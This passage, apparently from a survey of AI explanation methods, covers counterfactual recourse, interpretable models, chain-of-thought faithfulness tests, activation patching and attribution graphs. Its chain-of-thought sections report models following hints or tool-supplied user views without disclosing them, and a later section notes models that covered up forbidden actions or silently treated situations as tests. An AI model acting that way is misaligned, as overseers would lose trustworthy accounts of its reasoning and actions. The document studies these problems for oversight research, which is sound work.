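1. Work out what is particular to this applicant, here the 2,500 of her savings that didn't come from her income.
2. Set her income to 85,000.
3. Recalculate whatever income affects. Her savings rise to 28,000, which brings her total to the required 225,000.

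By their measure of effort, which compares each deliberate change with the range of that feature in the data, the pay rise takes about half as much effort as saving another 5,000. The result still looks further from her original data, because two numbers have changed rather than one.

Ignoring such effects can also produce advice that fails. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who learn that a higher rice field would give a better yield. Moving uphill also lowers the temperature, so the yield may not improve. They prove that changing just the features named in a counterfactual generally guarantees the predicted outcome only if those features don't affect any others.

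The researchers compared the two approaches on German credit records. For a man of 32 whom the model rated a risky customer, the nearest counterfactual was being six years older. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 people, following the nearest counterfactual would have taken on average 39% more effort than following the causal recommendation for one type of model, and 65% more for another. Nobody followed the advice, and the figures depend on the researchers' own measure of effort and on equations they fitted to the data, but they do show how far the two methods can disagree.

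The correction needs a causal model that lenders rarely have. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proved that when an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without the true equations, however much data they collect. The proof uses two models that make the same predictions for every observation and experiment. For one person, the first model predicts that a change would leave a third feature at 0, while the second predicts that the feature would rise to K, which can be large. No data could show which is right, because that would require observing the same person both with and without the change.

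They therefore replace the guarantee with a probability. One method averages over many plausible sets of equations, and the other estimates the average effect of an action on similar people. Both still assume that somebody knows which features affect which others.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. People can use counterfactuals to find mistakes in their records, and a mistake in one entry needn't affect the others. If the lender has wrongly recorded two missed payments for Ana, she can tell from "you would have got the loan with no missed payments" which entry to dispute. This justifies leaving out causal models when someone is contesting a decision, but not when someone is about to change jobs because of the explanation.

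### Which change is smallest

Even without causal complications, "nearest" can mean different things. Suppose two lenders both use Ana's formula but have different customers. Among the first lender's customers, the median absolute deviation is 10 for income, 3 for years in the job and 1 for missed payments. Among the second lender's, it is 20, 2 and 1. Each of these changes would get Ana approved:

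| Change | Distance, first lender | Distance, second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by 15 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Three more years in the job | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Two fewer missed payments | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The first lender would tell Ana to stay in her job and the second would tell her to earn more, although they judge her identically. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that neither scale measures how hard the change would be for her. If she could qualify through either a raise or six more months in her job, and the raise would take six months of gruelling work, she might as well wait. If she needs the money now and has a better-paid offer, income is the useful feature to mention.

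They identify four assumptions that explanations of this kind usually leave unstated:

- each feature corresponds to something a person can do;
- the spread of values in the data puts different features on a common scale;
- the decision can be treated separately from the rest of the person's life;
- the model stays the same, has only two outcomes, and never penalises a step in the recommended direction.

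The third fails for someone who wants to change jobs to get better health insurance and learns that staying in her current job would help her get credit. The fourth fails if the lender also sets interest rates. An applicant who wants a low rate may learn only how to get a loan at a high one, and not realise that the advice for a lower rate would have been different.

One reply is to offer several counterfactuals and let the person choose, as Wachter and colleagues recommended. This is probably the best remedy when the lender doesn't know Ana's circumstances. But Barocas and colleagues point out that enough of these explanations would reveal the model. If Ana learns that either an income of 45 or four years in the job would be enough, she can already estimate how much extra income counts the same as another year in the job. A lender that wants to protect its formula will therefore limit how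 many counterfactuals it gives.

The lender could also find out more about her health, family and plans, so that it can choose well on her behalf. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because she would have to give up privacy to get an explanation that is meant to give her more control. People tell lawyers private things for similar reasons, but lawyers have a duty to act in their clients' interests and lenders do not. A lender could recommend whichever route leads to the most profitable loan.

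Barocas and colleagues also report a proposal by Wachter and colleagues to treat a counterfactual as a promise. If Ana did what the explanation recommended, the lender would have to approve her even if it had since changed its model. This would not protect her from advice that was wrong for her.

The objection that seems hardest to answer is that searching for the easiest change favours features a person controls, so a correct explanation can omit that the decision depended mostly on race. Someone who suspects discrimination needs a test that deliberately changes race.

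### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use models that people can understand directly, rather than try to explain "black box" models, which are secret or too complicated for people to understand. In Rudin's view, explaining black box models for decisions about people's health or liberty perpetuates bad practice and could do catastrophic harm.

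*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposed rule that nobody may use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. If governments adopted the rule, black boxes would probably almost disappear from such decisions. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, so they have no grounds for thinking they need a black box.

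This is persuasive for lending, where the inputs are a modest number of facts with ordinary names. An organisation that hasn't tried a simple scoring formula has little reason to complain that its neural network is difficult to explain. The rule as stated may be too strict, since proving that no such model exists is much harder than searching carefully and failing to find one. It is also of little use for tasks such as writing and conversation, for which nobody has built an interpretable system that performs as well as a large language model.

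An interpretable model also doesn't solve all of the applicant's problems. The lender may keep it secret, and even someone who can read the formula in Karimi and colleagues' example would get bad advice from it if they didn't know how income affects savings.

### Dependence without mechanism

A counterfactual has an advantage over the simplified stand-ins for a model that many explanation tools produce, because anyone who can run the model can enter the altered data and see whether the outcome changes. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that the makers of a stand-in have to trade its simplicity against its accuracy and the range of inputs it covers.

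The check shows that the outcome depended on the altered features, but not how the model computes the outcome. A lender could calculate scores with Ana's formula or look up every possible application in an enormous table, and no test that varies the inputs could tell the two apart. Ana can plan without knowing which method the lender uses, but an engineer repairing the system needs to know, because changing one weight in the formula affects every applicant, while changing one entry in the table affects only applicants with exactly those figures.

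Testing a model on some inputs also doesn't show how it treats others. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job, but not those who have stayed for five or more. A tester who tried only one year and four years would tell applicants that staying longer helps, and an applicant who followed this advice and stayed for five or more years would lose the loan. Even an accurate counterfactual is therefore not enough on its own for the student preparing for GOV-1.

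### Explanations of decisions about text

A CV has no separate field for gender that software can change. Replacing "she" with "he" may leave other signs of gender, such as a name or a women's football team. Researchers comparing methods for explaining decisions about text also have no correct answer to check the methods against, because nobody knows how the same CV would have read if its author had been a man.

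In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by creating documents whose causes they knew. They built three collections: personal statements from job applicants, interviews with nurses about the risk of workplace violence, and descriptions of symptoms. For the applicants, they wrote a structural causal model in which, for example, gender affects education and work experience, which affect how well qualified the person is. GPT-4o then turned each set of facts into a statement, using an invented persona and an outline based on real statements.

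To make the counterfactual version, they change one fact, such as gender, and recalculate everything it affects while keeping the original random influences. GPT-4o then writes the statement again with the same persona and outline, and with no randomness in its word choice. Karimi and colleagues used the same three steps for the pay rise. The model under study reads both versions, and the difference between its outputs is the reference effect.

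An explanation method has to estimate this effect without seeing the second version. Toker and colleagues scored eight methods on how far their estimates were from the reference, and on how often they put two changes in the right order of importance. They tested them on five models. These are some of the average results for individual decisions:

| Method | Error (lower is better) | Correct order (higher is better) |
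|---|---|---|
| Find a similar document, using a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Find a document with similar predicted facts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Find a similar document, using a general-purpose measure | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Ask a language model to write the counterfactual | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The best methods look for an existing document that resembles the original but differs in the attribute being tested, such as one about a similar applicant of the other gender. Asking a language model to rewrite the text got the order right only about half the time, roughly as often as guessing would.

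The rewriting method had outperformed matching on CEBaB, an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest this was because people had written CEBaB's reference texts by editing reviews, and language models imitate such edits well. If so, methods scored well on CEBaB partly by editing as a person would.

Their reference answers are exact, but only for an artificial world that they designed and GPT-4o wrote, so they call the answers "silver" rather than gold. They also measure an effect that not every questioner wants. In the applicants' world, changing gender also changes education, so the reference effect includes the effects of both changes. But a woman who suspects that a hiring model marked her down for being a woman wants to know what would have happened if her gender had been different and her education the same.

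The same texts can show how strongly a model reacts to each fact. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o and another general-purpose model reacted less to race, gender and age than the models they had trained on the data, and they suspect that developers trained the general-purpose models to do so. But when predicting violence against nurses, GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race than the other four models, and more strongly than the artificial world warranted. An employer therefore couldn't infer from the results on job applicants that GPT-4o generally ignores race.

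### Whether stated reasons include the cause

Many language models now write out their working, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, and this can serve as an explanation of the answer. To test whether it is faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the answer switches to B when the hint is included, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

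The foil in this test is the answer the model gave without the hint. A chain of thought that discusses the chemistry and omits the professor may include real causes of the answer, but it leaves out the one that made the model switch.

Chen and colleagues ran such tests in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Young repeated the tests with 12 open-weight models and collected 10,276 cases in which the answer had switched to the hinted option. The models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of their cases. Model size was a poor predictor of this rate.

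These percentages depend heavily on who is counting. Young used another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. A second procedure looked for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of AI judges:

| Hint | Acknowledged, single AI judge | Acknowledged, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
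| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Almost every response swayed by an expert mentioned the expert, but the judge classified only about half of them as presenting the expert's opinion as a reason for the answer. Young's acknowledgement rate for DeepSeek-R1 was also 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. More explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgement and updates to the model could all have contributed to the difference. A model's acknowledgement rate therefore means little without the details of the test.

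The final answer is often less informative than the chain of thought. In a rough keyword count, Young found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A user who sees only the final answer would get an explanation that omits the decisive cause, even when the model had written it in its chain of thought.

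Newer models still omit hints from their explanations. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that each model could usually answer correctly. All of them followed simple hints more often than chance would explain. Undisclosed use of hints ranged from 3% of questions for two of the models to 38% for GPT-5.5, after subtracting how often each model picked the same wrong option without a hint. The model that followed hints most often was not the one that concealed them most often, so we can't infer how much a model's explanations leave out from how easily hints sway it.

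Some hints gave the answer only if the model did a calculation. Most models followed these hints little more often than chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of them, but almost always disclosed that it had.

AI agents that fetch emails and files have more places to pick up an undisclosed influence. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, asked 15 models about topics such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied evidence of the user's political views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. When an answer matched the user's views, every model was less likely to have recorded a decision to tailor it if the evidence came from the tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also acknowledged tailoring less often when given raw emails than when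 given a plain summary of the user's views. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did little to close the gap between messages and tools.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on an agent's stated reasons, because the explanation is most likely to be incomplete about what a tool returned. Users know what they wrote, but they may never have seen the tool's output. Gema and colleagues excluded cases where the model had taken a firm position without the evidence. This makes it more likely that the evidence influenced the answers they counted, but it doesn't prove it for each one.

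Training can make such omissions more or less common. In an experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model was trained on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, it increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. Each of four changes to the training procedure made it mention them substantially more often.

Some studies of stated reasons don't test whether a model's answer depends on those reasons. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared DeepSeek-R1's explanations with the words that a separate, much simpler classifier treated as evidence. When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations cited more of the words that supported its answer. This shows that the explanations mention sensible evidence, but because a different model identified those words, it doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1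 used them.

Hint tests show that a model's answer depends on the hint, but not how the hint took effect. If the model never mentions the professor, the hint may have fixed its answer as B before it wrote any working, or may have influenced every step of the working. The inputs and outputs would be the same in both cases, so only examining the model's internal states could distinguish them.

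## Tests that change a model's internal states

Anyone who runs a model can record its internal values, but a recording doesn't show which values affected the answer, so researchers change them to find out. Suppose a remark about a Stanford professor has switched a model's answer to B. In a test called activation patching, a researcher asks the question again with the remark, but replaces some of the internal values with those from a run without it. If the answer switches back, the remark took effect at least partly through the replaced values.

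### Copying a value between runs

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) applied a version of the method to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is very small by current standards. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model tends to continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it as a test case.

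Wang and colleagues studied the model's attention heads, the components that move information from one word's position to another's. GPT-2 small has 12 in each of its 12 layers. To patch one head:

1. Run the original prompt and record how far the model favours "Mary" over "John".
2. Run a second prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to", and save the head's output.
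3. Run the original prompt again, putting the saved output in place of the head's own, and let the model finish its calculation.
4. Measure how much Mary's lead has changed.

The lead is the difference between two logits, the scores a model gives to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two words' probabilities. GPT-2 small's average lead for the right name was 3.56, which makes that name about 35 times as likely as the other (*e* to the power 3.56).

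A head's output also changes what later heads do. To separate direct effects from indirect ones, Wang and colleagues devised path patching, which replaces only what a head sends to a chosen destination. They began at the model's output and worked backwards. Patching three heads in the last few layers greatly reduced the right name's lead over John. These "name movers" attend mostly to the right name and copy whatever name they attend to. Four earlier heads reduce the name movers' attention to John, and those four use the output of heads that detect that John's name has occurred before.

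Together these heads find the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. A set of components responsible for a behaviour is called a circuit, and this one has 26 heads.

### Two comparisons in one test

The result of a patching test depends partly on which two answers it compares. Because the test measures Mary's lead over John, John is the foil. A head that raises both names' scores equally, because a person's name fits there, doesn't change the lead, so the circuit doesn't include it. That head would matter to someone who asked why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "the".

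The foil affects how good the model seems at the task. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of about 80% for the model, presumably because some other word often ranks first.

The other comparison is between the two prompts. What the model does with the second prompt, about Alice, Tom and Sarah, is also a foil. The test therefore addresses a question about two cases, like "Why did you refuse Ana but approve Bo?", and the answer leaves out whatever the cases share.

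Patching the loan formula would work the same way. Copying Bo's points for missed payments into Ana's calculation would get her approved, and so would copying Cy's points for income. Which step we identify as the "circuit" for Ana's refusal therefore depends on whether we compare her with Bo or Cy.

The same can happen in GPT-2 small. Suppose the second prompt were "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". This prompt also repeats a name, so a head that signalled only that *some* name had occurred twice would have the same output in both runs. Patching that head would have no effect, and a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use it. Patching heads that signal *which* name occurred twice would still have an effect.

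In many of their tests, Wang and colleagues switched attention heads off by replacing their outputs with an average over many prompts. They used prompts with three unrelated names, because ordinary prompts for the task all repeat a name and their average would have kept that information. They also tried setting outputs to zero, but this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the usual average.

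A claim that "these heads produce the answer" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the second prompt and the pair of answers. Without both, readers can't tell which question the explanation answers.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness, one of three criteria that Wang and colleagues proposed for a circuit, requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the whole model. When they switched off every head outside the circuit, the correct answer's lead fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This criterion is weaker than requiring an explanation to match what actually produced the outcome, because a circuit could reach the right answer by a route that the whole model doesn't rely on.

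When the researchers switched off all the name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. The name movers therefore fail a simple but-for test, like the religion of the applicant whom Billy rejected. Path patching avoids this problem much as Halpern's definition does, by holding the other heads at the values they actually had.

The completeness criterion is meant to catch missing spare parts. If C is the circuit, M the whole model and F the average lead, then for every set K of parts of the circuit,

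|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In other words, the same damage should have the same effect on both. Suppose a model has two parallel routes to an answer and an explanation includes only one. It passes the faithfulness test, but if we remove that route, the circuit fails while the model carries on.

Wang and colleagues tested a sample of the possible sets K, since nobody can test them all. The circuit did well when they removed parts at random or removed a whole class of heads. But a search for the most damaging sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original lead, so the circuit is incomplete. Most of the sets that revealed this had no obvious meaning.

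Minimality excludes unnecessary parts by requiring each part to make a difference, at least when certain others are switched off. All of them did, though for some the difference was only about 1% of the original lead.

The criteria can favour different explanations. A smaller circuit, which leaves out the spare name movers and some heads that work against the right name, came within 0.1 of the model's full lead. It is at least as faithful as the larger circuit, but random damage quickly showed that it was less complete.

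Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on repetition, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. To test this, they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the usual prompts. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%.

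They admit that somebody could have thought of this trick without knowing about the circuit. Some heads also behave in these longer sentences in ways their account doesn't explain. Their explanation is therefore partial in both of Vaassen's senses, because it omits some causes and holds only for one family of prompts. It also covers little of what the layers of ordinary neurons between the heads do, although the model can't do the task if all of these layers except the first are switched off.

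### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even when a circuit passes such tests, other explanations may also fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple true-or-false functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found more than one in every case. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms also matched the network's internal causes, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

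Algorithms with different intermediate steps can compute the same function. For example, one way to compute "exactly one of A and B is true" is to check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "A without B" and for "B without A", and accept either. If the values inside a network fit both descriptions, we can't determine by patching them which algorithm the network "really" uses.

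The explanations here answer the same question, and they can't all be the whole truth about how the network works. This is more troubling than the variety Yao described, where several correct explanations of an output answer different questions.

The result may not carry over to large models, because the networks were tiny and their tasks artificial. But a large model has far more parts in which to find a match, and nobody can list all the candidates to check. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the concepts inside the same language model reported different results.

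A better reply is to ask for more kinds of evidence. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria. Wang and colleagues' smaller circuit, for example, is a rival explanation that met one criterion but failed another. Adding criteria should leave fewer explanations, though more than one may remain.

How much this matters depends on the use. An engineer who wants to stop a model making a certain mistake can use any circuit that lets them correctly predict what a repair will do, but an investigator who says publicly that a model did something *because of* a particular internal process needs to rule out the alternatives.

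### Attribution graphs

An attention head can perform many unrelated functions, which makes it hard to use as a unit for explaining how a model processes arbitrary text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the methods paper behind Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, replaced some of the model's parts with ones that are easier to interpret and traced causes through the resulting model.

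The replacement imitates the model's layers of ordinary neurons. Its units are called features, and many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as "Michael Jordan" or "say a sport". Training minimises the total of two quantities:

Σ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖W‖ × a)

Here y is the output of an original layer and ŷ is the imitation, so the first sum penalises inaccuracy. In the second sum, a is a feature's activity, W is the weights through which it acts on later layers, and λ and c are constants. Tanh levels off for large values, so this sum behaves roughly like a count of active features. The largest replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and about 235 of them were active for each word or part of a word.

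The replacement model imitates the original imperfectly. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original on half of a set of fairly difficult prompts. To study one particular prompt, the researchers therefore add corrections that make the outputs match exactly. These corrections appear in the diagram as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no causes of their own, so causes cannot be traced back past them.

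The researchers also freeze which positions each attention head draws information from, and how much. The influences on a feature then add up, like the points in Ana's score. The strength of each arrow in the resulting "attribution graph" is the activity of the feature it starts from, multiplied by a weight.

The 18-layer model completed the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and the graph for this prompt contains two main routes. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that favour sports in general, which would explain why the model named a sport rather than a city. The other runs from "Michael Jordan" to features that favour basketball and count against football, which would explain why it named basketball rather than football.

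A full graph can have millions of arrows, so software removes the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report what happens to the completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from known sources rather than from error nodes or removed ones:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
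| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This is a rare measurement of the trade-off between detail and readability. But the score measures coverage of the replacement's calculation, not how much a reader understands.

A stricter "replacement score" counts only influence that can be traced from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. One representative graph, before pruning, scored 0.80 for completeness but 0.61 for replacement. An explanation can therefore account for most of the influence at each step and still miss more than a third of the influence between prompt and output.

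Neither score shows that the original model works like its replacement, so the researchers test this by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one route that works out the last digit and another that estimates the rough size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. If suppressing the features for the 9 had likewise made it add 6 to 6, the answer would have been 92, but the model answered 91.

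More generally, the strength of one feature's influence on another in the graphs predicted fairly well the effect of removing the first from the original model (a rank correlation of 0.72). Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but much less accurate over many layers. The graphs therefore show the broad route of influence more reliably than the size of each effect.

The method fails on some prompts. When asked when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered B. The graph attributes this answer to a feature for words that follow "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The crucial step was selecting which part of the prompt to attend to, and the method holds attention fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention to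 the graphs. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, although an outcome may depend on a feature that something else has switched off. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To find the "can't answer" features, the researchers paired prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and studied the features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. They expect such pairs to be key to many future analyses, so the foil helps researchers discover causes as well as choose which to report.

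These limits make it less surprising that Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Erasing concepts from a vision model

Researchers tracing a model usually start with its parts and then try to name them. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a list of words, such as "harbour" and "forest", and tests which of these concepts an image classifier needs.

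An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, z, and then turns z into a label. Canizales and colleagues represent each concept as a direction in the space of these lists. They find each direction by feeding sentences that mention the concept to CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. For classifiers other than CLIP, they also have to translate between the classifier's numbers and CLIP's.

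To erase a concept, they change z so that this concept's strength becomes zero while the others stay the same. One of their three methods uses the formula

r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t)

where r is the altered list and the columns of C are the concept directions. Cᵀz gives the present strength of every concept, and t gives the desired strengths, with zeros for the erased ones. G⁺ is computed from C and corrects for overlap between concepts, since "boat" and "harbour" point in similar directions.

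Erasing concepts from a model's internal states can give two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that is enough to keep the label when all the others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the label. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no concept can be dropped without losing the effect. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was enough to keep the label. The contrastive explanations have a vague foil, because any other label counts as a change. Someone who asks why the model saw a ship rather than a lorry may instead learn why it saw a ship rather than an aeroplane.

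To avoid testing every combination, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the label away from the original. They offer some experimental support for this, but a similar assumption about pixels failed in Kelly and Chockler's ladybug example.

A single image can have hundreds or thousands of explanations. One search found an average of more than 10,000 abductive explanations per image for lakes that a classifier mistook for pasture. The number also depends on the erasure method. For correctly labelled cars, the same search found about 1,602 contrastive explanations per image with the formula above, but 56 and 167 with the other two methods. Time limits account for some of the difference, but the choice of erasure method affects the result much as the choice of second prompt does in patching.

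Most of these explanations apply to few images. For each of the four behaviours analysed in detail, at least one erasure method needed five or fewer explanations to cover every image, and the others typically needed no more than ten. Explanations with one or two concepts covered more images than longer ones.

This result favours short explanations, but it is partly due to arithmetic. A list of 300 concepts contains 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million sets of three, so two images are much less likely to share the same long explanation than the same short one. The result supports using short explanations to summarise what a classifier does across many pictures, but it doesn't show that one or two concepts fully explain how it classifies any single picture.

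The explanations can also reveal that a classifier relies on irrelevant concepts. Many explanations mixed relevant concepts with irrelevant ones, as judged by the AI model Gemini 3 Pro. "Fairy" and "coal" were among the most widely shared explanations for satellite photographs of crops. Either the classifier was using something irrelevant, or the direction for "fairy" also picks up something that occurs in fields. An auditor would have to look at the photographs to find out which.

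### From full accounts to practical tools

By late 2025, some leading researchers had stopped trying to explain fully how a model works. That December, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, measuring its progress by experiment.

Anthropic's team has made a similar change, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). The team used to aim mainly at understanding models fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, including monitoring models for problems that aren't stated in their outputs and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

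One reason for these tests is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people want to know why.

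Some newer tools describe a model's state without tracing a whole circuit. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe internal values in words and another to rebuild the values from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used the method to find cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, offer preliminary evidence for a better way to read the concepts a model uses partway through its calculation.

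These tools show what information is present in a model, but not whether that information affected its behaviour. For example, a model may represent the fact that it is being tested and still behave as it would have otherwise. To establish a cause, someone has to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changes.

Some researchers still support the older aim of explaining a network through its original neurons. Cammarata argues, in passages quoted by thezvi, that a network's own mechanisms are the building blocks that people can understand. If he is right, researchers could trace causes through those neurons and would have less need for a replacement model with error nodes. But they would still have to choose a comparison and decide which of the many active neurons to mention.

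### Who can use these explanations

All of these methods require access to a model's internal values. For a commercial model, usually only the developer and any auditors it lets in have that access, but outsiders can study models with public weights. The *circuit-tracer* software, according to its PyPI page, builds attribution graphs for any model that already has a suitable replacement. Neuronpedia reports that researchers from five organisations worked together to reproduce and extend the method.

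The explanations also take skill and patience to read. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and that their short accounts of a graph simplify an already partial picture. An engineer repairing a model may find the effort worthwhile, because a circuit shows where to intervene.

For a rejected applicant, an attribution graph would be a better-labelled version of Vaassen's list of nodes. It would also describe only the decision on one application, so it would be of little use to the student preparing for GOV-1.

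She could still benefit if an expert used these methods on her behalf. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions revealed traits a model could infer about its user, such as gender or occupation. An auditor might similarly discover that a hiring model had inferred applicants' gender from CVs that never stated it. The auditor could then change only the inferred gender inside the model and test whether this affected who got the job.

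## Experiments with people on amount, contrast and audience

An auditor who finds out why a hiring model rejected someone still has to explain it to that person. Tests on the model can show that an explanation is faithful, but finding out whether it helps people requires an experiment with them. Researchers usually give several groups different explanations of the same AI outcomes and compare the groups.

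Researchers have tested whether explanations improve satisfaction, trust, understanding and decisions. They mostly measure satisfaction and trust with questionnaires. To measure understanding, they either ask people how well they understand the system or test whether people can predict its outputs, a task known as forward simulation. To measure decisions, they count how often people choose correctly, with the AI's help or afterwards without it.

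An explanation may improve one of these without improving the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes an experiment on how evidence and explanations help people check an AI system's fact-checking verdicts. This experiment concerns people's decisions more than their understanding of the model.

### More detail about a music recommender

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two ways of simplifying an explanation. One is to reduce completeness by describing less of the system. The other is to reduce soundness, a property close to faithfulness, by describing a simpler calculation than the real one.

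They built a working music recommender. It found Last.fm users who liked the same artists as the participant, collected other artists those users played, and picked songs with 100 decision trees, each a chain of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had recommended it. There were four or five people in each group:

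| Group | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | A sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes |
| Low soundness, high completeness | One test on one feature | 15 | Yes |
| Medium on both | One simplified tree | 10 | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | A sample of the real trees | 5 | No |

The researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements each person made about the recommender from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Three of the four highest scores came from the group with the fullest and most accurate explanations. Most of the medium group, which the researchers had expected to do best, scored near the bottom. Accurate detail without the overview also worked badly. People who saw the real trees asked for more information or expressed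 uncertainty about twice as often as the others (7.0 times each, compared with 3.3).

Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than soundness. The design makes this hard to establish, because the only group given explanations low in soundness was also given very complete ones. The study also had few participants and no significance tests, so it is better for suggesting ideas than for proving them.

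The study's three lowest trust scores came from people who saw only one test on one feature, and one of them couldn't understand why the sheet kept citing loudness. When participants were asked separately whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important, their answers differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. Someone who senses a problem with an explanation may therefore not know whether it is false or incomplete.

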